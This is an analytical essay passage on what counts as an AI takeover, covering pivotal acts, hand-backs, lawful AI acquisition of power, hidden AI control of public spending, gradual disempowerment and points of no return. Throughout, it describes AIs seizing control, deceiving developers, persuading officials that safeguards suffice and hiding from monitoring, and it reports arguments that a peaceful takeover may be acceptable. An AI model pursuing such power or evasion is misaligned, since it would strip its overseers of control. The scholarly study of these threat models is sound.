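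The most famous example is closer to a takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), argues that whoever first builds a safe and very powerful AI must stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. He expects that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He illustrates the necessary act with "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train AI. He doesn't recommend this particular act, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power needed, and he denies that anything much weaker would work. The builders would therefore have to run a system that could kill everybody but was designed not to.

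On the capacity view, such a system has taken over before it destroys any chips. On the act view, it is less clear whether destroying them counts as a takeover. The AI would defeat every government on one matter but leave them free to decide the rest, which is much less than control over the world. It would also be following its builders' instructions, so people who objected might call it a human takeover and blame the builders.

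Yudkowsky doesn't describe how the AI's control would end, presumably because he is thinking of a single act. But companies could make more chips. Unless something else had made the world safe in the meantime, the AI would have to burn the new ones too, or stop anyone from making them. It would then have lasting control over one industry, and someone would have to decide when it should stop. Arbital lists another possible act, preventing all hostile superintelligences, and says that in the nice case the prevention would be temporary. It doesn't explain who would end the prevention or how. So a pivotal act doesn't have to lead to AI rule, but acts that work by holding others back seem to require something like it for as long as the danger lasts.

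Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objects to planning such acts at all. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he considers an AI lab that intends to use its AI to shut down every other lab by force, perhaps by hacking their computers, destroying their hardware or threatening them. He predicts that most of the harm would come long before the lab acted. Other institutions would distrust it, and it would distrust its own people as it hired staff who didn't share its "us against the world" attitude. Rival labs would fear for their safety and race harder. If the lab did get a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it. The AI it used to invade other people's property might also be deceptive or misaligned.

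Critch also finds a gap in the reasoning behind the plan. He agrees that advanced AI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build something deadly. But he denies that the first lab must therefore destroy the others. He thinks the lab would probably have developed other surprising capabilities before it had such a powerful AI, and could show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger and could then help regulate the technology. He also thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, as long as AI labs aren't the ones planning to build them.

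One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered governments but given up on persuading them. If so, much of the dispute is about how governments would respond to better evidence, and Critch's argument gives only modest reason for optimism about that.

A promise to hand control back wouldn't address most of Critch's objections. Rival labs would be frightened as soon as they learned of the plan, and the promise wouldn't reassure them much because they couldn't know whether the lab or its AI would keep it.

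In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes reaching the same safety through many institutions. For example, several states and companies might separately secure the internet and install electromagnetic-pulse devices to disable computers running rogue AI. No single actor would control the whole system, so nobody would have to hand control back. In the comments, Yudkowsky asks who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He calls the arrangement a global dictatorship and asks whether we can be sure it would stay friendly to its citizens. He says he talks about burning GPUs because it is obviously frightening, whereas vague plans sound gentler than they are.

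Yudkowsky's questions are fair, since a network that has to be ready to shut down any computer in the world can't have a planned end. But "dictatorship" assumes that one person or group would run it, which is what Critch wants to avoid. If twenty states each controlled part of the network and any could withdraw, it would be much weaker than a dictatorship and probably much less reliable.

### What a hand-back can't restore

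Suppose an AI gives control back properly, leaving when it said it would and destroying its power to return. People would be in control again, but the world would be different from before the takeover.

The most obvious loss is lives. If the AI killed a million people to gain control, or let them die because it had other priorities, giving control back would not revive them. Nor would it revive anyone who died fighting to end the AI's rule when it was about to end anyway.

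People would also have trouble trusting one another, because some of them would have helped the AI. They would have trouble trusting their machines too, and many would doubt that the AI had really gone. A government might reasonably keep its emergency powers for years in case the AI came back, and a future AI that was perfectly safe might never convince anyone that it was.

Institutions could be harder to revive than buildings. If an AI ran the courts and power stations for thirty years, most of the judges and engineers who knew how to do the work would have retired. After Goertzel's 200 years, nobody alive would have governed anything, unless people had extended their lives or kept up some form of self-government. A long and kind rule might therefore make the hand-back less meaningful, because people would no longer know how to use the control they received and might well ask the AI to resume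 it.

It is also not always clear who should receive control. The AI that rules from March to June can return each country to the same officials. After a century of AI rule, those officials would all be dead and their countries might have merged or disappeared, so the AI would have to choose new rulers or design the elections that chose them. That could be the most important decision of its reign. If it left without doing either, power might go to whoever could get it, which is what Hobbes expects when a ruler dies and nobody has the right to name another.

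The world after a hand-back would not necessarily be worse. Goertzel's Nanny would also have a mandate to help abolish disease and scarcity, and people would presumably keep those gains. But a hand-back reverses only the AI's control, and the longer the AI has ruled, the fewer of the other changes can be undone.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that on each day humans are in control, there is a 0.1% chance that an AI seizes control, and on each day an AI is in control, there is a 1% chance that it hands control back. Suppose also that an AI never loses control in any other way.

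The chance of at least one seizure within a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

Periods of human control last 1,000 days on average, and periods of AI control last 100 days. In the long run, the share of time under AI control is therefore

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

But no AI keeps control permanently. The chance that an AI is still in control after *n* days is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 93% after a week and 2.6% after a year, and it approaches zero as *n* grows.

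Two forecasters could agree completely about what will happen and still publish very different probabilities of an AI takeover if they define "takeover" differently. In this world, the probability of a takeover in the first year is 31% if any seizure of control counts, about 29% if the AI must then hold control for at least a week, and under 1% if it must hold control for at least a year. If control must be permanent, the probability is zero, although people will spend about one day in eleven under an AI's rule.

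Now add one more possibility. On each day of AI control, there is also a 0.2% chance that the control becomes irreversible, perhaps because safeguards against rivals now stop the AI from leaving too. Assume that a hand-back and this kind of lock-in never happen on the same day. The chance that a given seizure ends in lock-in is then

0.002 / (0.01 + 0.002) = 1/6

So about one seizure in six ends in permanent AI control, and in the other five the AI hands control back. Humans may lose and regain control several times before a seizure becomes permanent. The chance that lock-in has happened is about 4% after one year and 43% after ten, and the average wait is about 18 years. Adding a daily chance of lock-in of only 0.2% raises the probability of eventual permanent control from zero to one.

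In this world, there is a 40% chance that the first five seizures all end in hand-backs, since (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.40. Many people might then conclude that AIs always give control back, but the sixth seizure would be just as likely as the first to end in lock-in.

The illustration assumes that the daily chances never change, which is unlikely. After one seizure, people would try to fix whatever had allowed it. If they made the chance of another seizure fall fast enough, lock-in might never come. The chance of a hand-back could also fall, as people forgot how to govern and the AI found more reasons to stay. Suppose there is no separate chance of lock-in, and the daily chance of a hand-back starts at 1% and each day falls to 99% of the previous day's value. Then the AI has about a 37% chance of never handing control back, even though the daily chance of a hand-back never reaches zero.

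## Can humans lose control when no AI seizes it?

People could lose control of the world without any AI seizing it. AIs might buy most of it, come to run it one job at a time, or disrupt it so badly that nobody is in charge. Joe Carlsmith and Matthew Barnett are among the few who have argued directly about whether any of this would be a takeover.

### Getting most of the power lawfully

Barnett, who favours faster AI development, raised the question in the comments on Carlsmith's post *What is it to solve the alignment problem*. He found the word "takeover" too vague and described a case to test it. In it, people give AIs legal rights, and the AIs gradually and lawfully acquire the vast majority of the world's wealth, political power and social status. The AIs are sentient, and most humans think of them as people, though most of the AIs' goals would seem strange to us. They can hold any office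 and write new laws. Humans survive and thrive, and many of them upload their minds to computers.

Carlsmith replied that, as he defines the term, this would be a takeover if most of the power ended up with AIs that aren't directly descended from human minds. It would count even if nobody broke a law or tried to take over, and even if the future was very good for people. He would also say that humans had been disempowered.

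He treats whether the takeover was *bad* as a separate question. It was bad if the AIs gained power by means that strongly violate the norms of human cooperation, such as violence, or if the future turned out to have very little value. He suggested calling the first kind an "uncooperative takeover" and the second a "bad-future takeover". He said Barnett's questions were pushing him a bit towards focusing on the uncooperative kind. With that focus, he could say that Barnett's AIs had done nothing bad, and he wouldn't first need to find out how good their future was.

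Carlsmith's definition depends on ancestry, so he asked how much power the uploaded humans would have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biological humans end up with 10% of the world's power, uploaded humans with 60% and other AIs with 30%. Under his definition this is not a takeover, but it would be one if the uploads had 30% and the other AIs 60%, even though biological humans would still have 10% and some of them might not notice any difference.

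A group can also hold most of the power without being in control. Right-handed people hold most of the world's wealth and political offices, but we don't say they have taken over, because they don't act together and mostly don't care who else is right-handed. Similarly, a million AIs with different goals might own most of the world without having taken over. Carlsmith could reply that humans would still have lost their say, and that this is what matters. That loss is a good reason to worry, but "disempowerment" already describes it.

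Carlsmith uses a narrower idea of takeover in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where he assumes that an AI takes part in a takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to one. Barnett's AIs might not meet this condition, since each might want only to sell its services and save the money. A note in the essay allows that AIs might start out wanting only a little more freedom or a few more resources, but Carlsmith expects them to aim at takeover directly at some point. His idea is presumably narrower because the essay is about AIs' motives.

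### Would a peaceful takeover be bad?

Barnett thinks a peaceful takeover would be much better than a violent one and "not very bad" in itself. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* in July 2024, he argued that AIs would usually have good reason to prefer peace. Wars are expensive, other AIs would have as much reason as humans to fight back against a conqueror, and an AI that lost might be shut down permanently. An AI that wanted paperclips could instead sell its labour and buy a huge number of them.

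Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, pointed out that fighting Neanderthals also harmed early humans, who had no single leader and often fought one another. The Neanderthals still died out, largely because of what our species did. Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out when it lives alongside a more intelligent one, but denied that this happens by default. One extinction can't settle what happens by default, but it does show that the harm war does to the stronger side is weak protection for the weaker one.

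Bales also thinks AIs may benefit more from human labour through trade than through force, since people would retaliate with help from their own AIs. But he notes that this gives AIs a reason to trade only while humans have something to offer. If AIs could do every job better themselves, they would gain little from human workers and lose one reason not to harm people.

Barnett's moral argument doesn't depend on any of this. He imagines silicon robots that are functionally identical to humans, including in their ability to feel happiness and pain. If they lawfully came to own most of the world, he thinks we would have no more reason to object than if some group of humans did. Anyone who worries about a peaceful takeover should therefore be able to name a morally relevant difference between these robots and the AIs they expect. He grants that such a difference would exist if AIs built an intergalactic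 civilisation in which nobody was sentient, but he doesn't think this is likely.

Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that such robots should be allowed to get rich, but he worried that we would be the ones creating them. He argued that if an oracle told us the babies in a certain creche would grow up to be extremely influential, we should take more care than usual over their upbringing. He also imagined AIs that had taken over peacefully and then decided that humans used too many resources. They might reduce people's rights by legitimate means, and then reduce the number of people, leaving only a small population in something like a nature reserve.

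The nature reserve shows that acting lawfully might guarantee little. Barnett's AIs can write laws, so once they held most of the offices, the law would forbid only what they had agreed to forbid. Their peaceful rise to power would be some evidence of their character, but not much evidence of what they would do next. Still, Barnett seems right that the means matter, because people who are slowly being outbid can vote, bargain and reconsider granting AIs more rights, while people under attack usually can't.

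### An AI that nobody knows about

Everybody knows who has the power in Barnett's case, but hardly anyone does in the case from the LessWrong thread on takeover mechanisms, where an AI secretly decides public spending. The AI works through so many separate parts, each of which looks like an ordinary dumb program, that nobody could point to one system or piece of software as the controller. The commenter who invented the case wasn't sure the whole thing would count as an AI.

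It is unclear whether this AI meets Carlsmith's definition of a takeover. It owns nothing and holds no office, so humans formally have all the power. But if having power means getting one's way when others want something else, the AI has a lot of power, at least over public decisions.

An AI's influence over public policy might grow one budget at a time, without a seizure of control that anyone could date. Whether the AI has a controlling position depends on what would happen if people found out. If they could simply replace the software, the AI would lose its influence once they did so, though it might keep that influence for a long time if nobody was likely to find out. If people found out and could do nothing about it, there would be a much stronger case that the AI had taken over, although only in public policy.

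It also matters how the AI gets its way. In the original case, three quarters of people want one thing and get another, so they have clearly lost something. If the AI instead persuades them to want what it wants, the majority gets its way every time. Bales says in a note that an AI that steered civilisation by shaping people's preferences and beliefs would not exactly have deprived them of influence, but that the case raises similar issues. It would be hard to count such cases as a loss of control, because democratic politics also consists largely of people trying to change one another's minds.

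### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose control without any AI being in charge, openly or secretly. People now influence the economy, culture and the state partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them. A company that depends on its workers has to keep them willing to work, and a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to listen to them at least a little.

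As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, even if AIs don't seek power together. Companies employ fewer people and let AIs make more of their decisions. AIs produce more of what people read and watch, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses. Governments become more efficient but need citizens less. These changes can reinforce one another, since people with less money have less say in politics, and a government that doesn't need them has less reason to protect their incomes.

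The loss could be relative or absolute. Suppose humans own all of an economy worth 100, and it grows to 10,000 while their share falls to 5%. They would have lost nearly all their relative power but would own 500, five times as much as before. Barnett's thriving humans are in roughly this position. In an absolute loss, people would end up with too little to meet their needs.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to an absolute loss, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. No single agent causes this loss, and it can't be traced to a single event. Switching off one dangerous AI would therefore not help, and much of the risk management would have to address the effects of the job losses, for example by making sure that people without jobs still had food and housing. Gradual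 disempowerment also differs in this way from a long-term correlation DSA, where each AI seizes some power for itself.

Some writers also call a gradual loss of control a takeover. In the subtitle of *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Eisenpress (2024) asks whether an AI takeover could happen gradually. Using one word for both processes makes sense if both leave humans powerless, but Kulveit and colleagues introduced their idea as a contrast with abrupt takeover. In their account, institutions might also keep running without serving anyone's goals in particular.

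### Doubts about the gradual account

The account seems to require people to watch themselves lose everything and do very little about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them. They leave out social conflict and organised opposition, although both have often changed what people did with a technology. He cites the historian Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

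Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is coming. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause upheaval before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity".

This is a good objection to the view that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show how often the opposition would win. Workers have often won concessions because employers couldn't do without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Opposition would probably work best early on, when there was less to oppose.

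*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* roughly guesses that the risk is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI has to be bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might do better and even increase our effective control. This is plausible, since someone who hires a good lawyer usually gets more of what she wants than someone who argues her own case. But she stays in control only if she can dismiss the lawyer and knows enough to notice when he is failing her.

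The same post asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. Part of the answer depends on whether groups get better at cooperating when everyone has AI help. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes a hypothetical arms race between several small states, each with its own AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to commit to threats, and the states with weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated deal for fear of losing out later. It leaves the question open, and there is little evidence yet for either answer.

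It is also unclear who would lose power. If AIs stay obedient, the people who own them can compete as well as anyone, and could keep everyone else alive at little cost to themselves. One participant in an online discussion of the paper estimated that feeding everyone currently costs about 1% of the world's output. Another replied that being fed is a low standard, and that a few people would still rule the rest, which would be a human takeover.

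### When one side's gain isn't the other's loss

Bales distinguishes two kinds of power and argues that AIs can gain one of them without humans losing any. Power *over* someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, and if one party has it illegitimately, the other is disempowered. Power *to* do things can grow for several parties at once. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, and her patients can do more as well. AIs with a wide range of goals would want this second kind of power, but humans would lose out only if something further happened, such as the AIs taking resources that people need or using what they have to gain power over people.

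Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. In *domination*, AIs hold illegitimate power over people. In *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. The humans Barnett describes are largely disenfranchised, but they thrive, so they are not incapacitated. Whether the AIs dominate them depends on what makes power legitimate, which Bales mostly leaves open.

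He also describes a case in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. The AIs might leave us alone because they care about us a little, or because we have weapons that could hurt them. By Carlsmith's definition this is a takeover, since AIs have most of the resources. But people would lose nothing they have now, only a say in a future they might otherwise have shaped. Bales leaves it partly open whether this counts as disempowerment.

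People can also lose power that nobody gains. Bales mentions a world that AI has made so complicated that humans struggle to understand it. Chin and colleagues point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that disruption alone can cause a loss of control. If thousands of AIs that order and deliver food began to react badly to one another and shops stayed empty for months, people would have lost control of their food supply without any AI gaining it.

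A group can also lose control by becoming unable to agree on any goals. AI-written propaganda might divide a country so deeply that no parliament could pass a budget, again without anyone necessarily taking control. Kasirzadeh's scenario, one of those Jedlička criticises, ends in something similar on a larger scale, as manipulation, surveillance, attacks on computer systems and economic trouble slowly build up until society collapses.

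This meaning of "losing control" is much wider than "takeover". Chin and colleagues accept that AIs far short of superintelligence can already cause some loss of control, and that people can lose control at a low level while keeping it at a higher level. For example, a family whose satnav sends them the wrong way has lost control of their journey for an hour, but they probably still control their holiday as a whole.

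### Is killing everyone a takeover?

An AI might kill every human without ever ruling anything. Suppose it releases a pathogen that kills everyone, then stops working a week after the last death because nobody is running the power stations. Nobody is left to resist the AI, but it has no lasting position of control.

The act view handles this case better than the position view. While the killing lasted, the AI imposed a decision on everyone that they couldn't stop. That seems close enough to overriding control, though one might object that releasing an incurable pathogen isn't the same as commanding anything. On the position view, the AI never took over, because it controlled nothing for long. That sounds absurd as a judgment of how bad the event was, but it is less absurd as a description, because killing the people in control is different from taking their place.

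If the AI could keep itself running, this would clearly be a takeover on the position view, because the AI could decide what happened on Earth for a very long time, perhaps more securely than any ruler with subjects. Whether the position view counts the case as a takeover therefore depends on whether the AI can keep the power stations working, even though that makes no difference to the people who died.

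"Disempowerment" fits extinction only a little better. Dung (2024) argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as an example. Chin and colleagues likewise list ceasing to exist among the ways of losing the ability to set goals, which is true, but that loss is a small part of what is wrong with being killed.

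Bales distinguishes disenfranchisement from extinction but explains how each can lead to the other. Disenfranchisement makes extinction more likely because, at present, people who want humanity to survive make many of the decisions. Extinction would normally end our influence, but Bales notes that humans might leave behind a plan for AIs to carry out after we were gone, and so still, in a way, shape the future.

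### Which cases to call takeovers

In business, a company that buys most of another's shares has taken it over, even if every sale was voluntary. But if ten thousand strangers each bought a few of those shares instead, the old owners would have lost the company without anyone having taken it over.

The same test works fairly well for AI. If an AI, or several AIs acting together, gains a controlling position by its own efforts, it makes sense to call this a takeover, whether it used missiles or money. If people knowingly give it the position, "handover" is a better word, although they may find it just as hard to reverse. If humans lose control but no AI or group of AIs gains it, humans have been disempowered without a takeover. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it depends on who can make decisions, not on how much AIs own in total.

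| Case | Who ends up in control? | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| AIs lawfully buy up most of the world and act together | The AIs | Takeover, though a cooperative one |
| AIs lawfully buy up most of the world and compete with one another | Nobody in particular | Disempowerment |
| A hidden AI decides public spending | The AI, if people couldn't stop it once they knew | Takeover of public policy |
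| Institutions gradually stop needing or serving people | Perhaps nobody | Disempowerment |
| A few people rule through obedient AIs | Those people | Human takeover |
| Badly interacting AIs leave the shops empty | Nobody | Loss of control |
| An AI kills everyone and keeps itself running | The AI | Takeover and extinction |
| An AI kills everyone and then stops working | Nobody | Extinction, after at most a brief seizure |

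Some cases will not fit into a single row. AIs that compete with one another might still cooperate against humans when it suits them, much as rival companies lobby together for lower taxes. It could then be hard to tell whether the AIs were acting together, and outsiders might find out only when people tried to take back some control.

Using one word for all of these cases makes it harder to see what would prevent each one. Testing an AI for deception may help stop it from seizing power, but it would not help people whose government no longer needs their taxes. They would need another source of income and another way to make politicians listen. A single word also makes it easy to react to one case with feelings that come from another. Someone who pictures killer robots may object to AIs owning property only because of that image, and someone who pictures Barnett's contented citizens may forget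 that the AIs in charge could later change the law.

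## When does it become too late to prevent a takeover?

It becomes too late to prevent a takeover when nothing people do can change the outcome, which might happen long before any AI seizes control. This matters for long-term plans. A student who spends six years training to work on AI safety could graduate when people still run every government but nobody can change where AI development is heading.

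Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argues that plans to prevent a takeover should depend on the *point of no return*, the day when "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He compares this to the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that, for disasters with delayed effects such as climate change, we should focus on when people can still act rather than when the disaster happens.

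The title of Kokotajlo's post uses "takeover" in two senses. "The day the AI takes over" is when an AI has firm political control of the world, gives humans orders and has a monopoly on violence, which is close to what the position view requires. "The date of AI takeover" is the point of no return. Separate terms would be clearer, because people could pass the point of no return without any AI ever taking political control.

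### Three ways to be too late

In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, somebody has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it in a "box", cut off from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it. Others will soon build and release their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned AI could oppose the released AIs. Those AIs might need years to conquer the world, but Kokotajlo thinks humans would already have lost.

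Another example involves no superhuman AI. Weak, narrow systems spread through the economy, and AI improves much faster than safety research does. By the time people want to slow down, or to keep AIs out of positions of power, AI is making so much money that political opposition to these measures is too strong, and they wish they had built a movement earlier.

The last example requires AI to be good only at persuasion. In it, political factions use persuasion tools until every issue is tribal and no government or AI project will take warnings about AI seriously. The people giving the warnings might also fall out with one another or become worse at finding the truth.

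No AI seizes control in any of these examples, and in the last one perhaps no AI could. So even on the capacity view, it could be too late to prevent a takeover before one has happened.

A takeover isn't certain just because it is too late to prevent one. Suppose the risk of a takeover is 20% and a public campaign could halve it. If persuasion tools make the campaign hopeless, the campaigners have passed their point of no return, but there is still an 80% chance of no takeover.

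### Why it might come early

In a follow-up post, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that an AI could put humans past the point of no return just by neutralising its opposition, without robot armies. He describes that opposition as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts about AI. If its developers' safety method had failed, the AI could convince officials that the method had worked, and many respected people would probably be telling them so already. His description of the opposition fits 2020 better than it fits now, when the EU's Code of Practice names loss of control as a risk, but neutralising the opposition might still be much easier than conquering anyone.

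He imagines a government that takes over its country's main computing centres and uses them to build a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which makes it too expensive to transform the economy quickly, but it is clever enough to persuade the government that modest safeguards are enough. The point of no return passes soon afterwards, while the AI is still working around those safeguards. People watching for rapid economic growth, or for an AI giving orders, would see neither at that point.

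Kokotajlo also thinks that by 1700, when European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, other peoples could no longer do much about which culture would dominate the world. World economic growth picked up only around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on historical analogies, and whether 1700 was too late depends on what people were trying to prevent. Most of the colonies eventually became independent, so it was not too late to end European rule, although it was too late to prevent the deaths that had already occurred under it.

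### The falling ball

A commenter on Kokotajlo's original post agreed that people have to act before a disaster happens. But the commenter objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world, because whether it is too late to stop something depends on the means available to stop it.

The commenter's example is a 1 kg ball that starts to fall. When does it become too late to keep it from hitting the ground? Nobody can say without knowing how they might catch it. Suppose they have a net that breaks if the ball's momentum, its mass times its speed, exceeds some limit. Ignoring air resistance, the ball gains 9.8 kg m/s of momentum every second, so the net stops working after

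time in seconds = limit in kg m/s ÷ 9.8

A net with a limit of 49 kg m/s can catch the ball only in the first 5 seconds of its fall, and one twice as strong can catch it in the first 10. (The comment gives the limit in units of force, but its answer, the limit divided by 9.8, is correct only for momentum.) If the ball lands after 8 seconds, it becomes too late to use the weaker net three seconds before the ball lands, whereas the stronger net can catch it until it lands.

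The commenter pointed out that it would be odd to use the ball's point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy. Similarly, a government can't decide how much power over data centres it needs from a forecast that it will be too late after 2030 to stop a takeover, because that date depends partly on how much power the government has. A president who could order those data centres to close might still be able to help years after a blogger no longer could.

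Kokotajlo replied that he agreed and had never thought otherwise. He meant the influence that a particular "we" still has, which could be a group or even one person. His definition does mention "we AI risk reducers".

The commenter still objected that there may be no single point at which most influence disappears, because influence in the real world is so complicated. The commenter added that anyone pessimistic about alignment should think people have already lost most of their chances, some when OpenAI launched and others in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment. Kokotajlo replied that, by his definition, most of the loss can't already have happened. He measures it from the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when they have lost most of that.

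His answer makes sense for planning, since nobody can now use the chances they had in 1960. But it means the date depends on when someone asks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group's influence falls from 100 in 2010 to 10 in 2025 and 1 in 2030. Members who asked in 2010 would put the point of no return no later than 2025, when they had lost 90% of their influence, while those who asked in 2025 would put it around 2030. Both could be right, so anyone comparing forecasts needs to know when the forecasters made them, as well as whose influence they meant.

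### Does the takeover itself have a date?

The commenter contrasted the point of no return with the takeover itself, which is a physical event on a definite date, such as the day nanobots take the Earth apart. A future AI historian could record exactly when the takeover happened, but not when the point of no return passed, because that date depends on assumptions about what people might have done.

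The contrast is less sharp for most takeovers. The dismantling of the planet would be easy to date, but an AI might have been in control for years by then. Coups are physical events too, yet Powell and Thyne often could not find two sources that agreed on the date and outcome of an alleged coup.

If a takeover is a lasting position of control, whether one has happened depends partly on what people could have used against the AI. An AI that could resist every police force might still lose to an army. A takeover is easier to date if it is a single act of seizing control, but applying the term "overriding control" still requires asking who could have overridden the AI.

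Someone else in the discussion defended Kokotajlo with the film *Armageddon*, in which people have to blow up an asteroid early enough for it to miss the Earth. The deadline for the explosion comes before the impact, even if we can't calculate it exactly. The same person noted that if "could" covers anything physically possible, there is hardly ever a point of no return, because somebody could always happen to type the source code of a friendly AI. The idea of a point of no return is useful only if we restrict "could" to things that people might realistically know how to do.

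### Lost will and lost ability

*AI timelines and points of no return* (2025) describes a "soft" point of no return, when people could in theory turn AI systems off but there is no longer enough geopolitical will to do so. The author thinks this would probably happen before people lose the ability to turn the systems off, and would be roughly as hard to recover from.

A commenter objected that political will comes and goes. A country's leader might become convinced of the danger and threaten war to force negotiations, or AI might put so many people out of work that they elect a party opposed to it. The author replied that the phrase was meant to describe a world in which AI has captured so much that nobody still has an independent will to govern, which is worse than a lack of interest.

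In *Irreversible (One-Hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation*, Ross and Woodward (2022) call a causal relation irreversible if undoing the cause doesn't undo the effect. Sometimes nothing else can undo the effect either, as when a patient dies or someone burns a letter. Sometimes something else can, as when a man's leg is broken by a falling bookshelf and lifting the shelf doesn't mend the leg, but a doctor might.

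Lost political will often seems recoverable, like the broken leg. If persuasion tools destroyed people's trust in one another, banning the tools might not restore it, but a frightening accident or a new generation of politicians might. The loss would be closer to permanent, like the burned letter, if AIs controlled what every politician read and could stop any accident from changing their minds. Before calling something a point of no return, we should ask whether every way to recover is gone or only the most obvious one.

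### One date or many chances?

*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) suggests thinking about all the decisions that will affect how advanced AI turns out. Some matter more than others, and some are easier to influence, depending partly on whether you know anyone close to the US president. The important decisions might all come within a day, be spread over five years, come in several bursts, or already have been made.

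An estimate of how much good someone can still do in each year is often more useful for planning than a single date. To use invented numbers, suppose someone could achieve 100 units of good over the next five years, with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 available in successive years. If she spends the first three years training and becomes three times as effective, she achieves only 3 × (10 + 5) = 45, so she should start work now. If the amounts come in the opposite order, training gives her 3 × (30 + 40) = 210, so she should train first. Her last chance to act comes in the fifth year in both cases, so knowing that date wouldn't tell her whether to train.

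She would also have to estimate those amounts, and the evidence might mislead her. *AI Red Lines* (2025) warns that people may cross the point of no return without realising it. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the research group EleutherAI, tries to model how this could happen. In the model, cooperative AI labour helps people find and fix misbehaviour but accidentally produces some uncooperative AI labour. That uncooperative labour hides from monitoring, and it spreads more when people miss more misbehaviour.

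In EleutherAI's model, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative under the best-guess settings, and small changes to those settings lead to a full takeover. Several of the settings are very uncertain, so the 25% is a weak forecast. The model is more useful as a warning that a fall in detected misbehaviour could mean either that AIs are behaving better or that they are hiding their misbehaviour better. EleutherAI suggests testing old, unchanged AI systems with new tools. If each new tool finds more misbehaviour in the same system, today's tests are probably missing a lot in the latest systems too.

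### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence. He says that if the AI isn't aligned, it kills everyone and nobody can try again. He thinks that if people could go back four years each time they failed, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

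Carlsmith's 2024 analysis defines the first critical try as the first time an AI or a group of AIs has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning that it could succeed in taking over. People can be safe from a takeover whatever the AIs want until that point, when their safety starts to depend on what the AIs choose. People might not know when an AI has gained this advantage.

Carlsmith argues that an unrecoverable failure need not be likely, so we can't judge how much danger we are in from the phrase "first critical try" alone. Much of what sounds alarming about a first critical try is also true of ordinary life. If you drink from a bottle of water that contains a deadly poison, you won't learn from your mistake, and you have to avoid poison in every later bottle too.

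The idea of a critical try also leaves room for people to learn beforehand. They might catch weaker AIs attempting a takeover and study why. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt after a lot of practice in which mistakes were less serious. Practice might not work as well with AI, because an AI that expects to lose may behave just like one that doesn't want to take over. Cotra's Alex, which behaves well until it expects a takeover to succeed, would pass every test its developers gave it before then. This is a serious reason to doubt such tests, but it is a claim about how AIs will behave and doesn't follow from the idea of a critical try.

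Getting the first try right doesn't remove the danger either, because developers might next build a more powerful AI with different goals and would have to get that one right too. The first try matters mainly because people would have the least experience then, and because a bad enough failure would leave no second try.

A critical try can also test developers' measurement of an AI's abilities rather than the AI's choices. If developers release a system because they are sure that it couldn't take over, and they have measured its abilities wrongly, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Carlsmith expects many arguments for the safety of AI systems in the near term to rely on claims that the systems couldn't take over.

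### When a failed try isn't the last

Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith bases his idea of takeover on an AI that seizes control and then gives it back. The answers in the table are inferences from the three views of takeover.

| What the AI does | Act view | Position view | Capacity view | Can people try again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could seize control but never tries | No takeover | No takeover, unless it already runs everything | Takeover | They haven't failed yet |
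| It tries, and people stop it | Failed attempt | Failed attempt | No takeover, if it never had a good chance | Yes |
| It seizes control and later hands it back | Takeover | Takeover, if nobody could have removed it | Takeover | Yes, if the AI lets them |
| It seizes control and keeps it | Takeover | Takeover | Takeover | No |
| It kills everyone, then stops working | Probably a takeover | No takeover | Takeover, if being able to kill everyone is enough | No |

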